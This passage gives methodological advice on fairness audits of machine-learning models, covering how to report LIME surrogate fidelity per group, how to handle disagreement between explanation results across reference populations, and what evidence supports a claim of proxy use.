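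An auditor who uses LIME or another surrogate should report its fidelity separately for each group, along with the number of people and the average error in each direction. Equal fidelity across groups, which complete SHAP explanations have by design, does not make the feature scores correct or stable.

Some disagreements will remain after all these checks, because the main reason found for a decision can depend on which reasonable reference population is used. The auditor should then publish the conflicting results and state the comparison used for each. An auditor should claim that the model uses a protected attribute or a proxy only after showing a change in the model's decisions that another auditor can reproduce.
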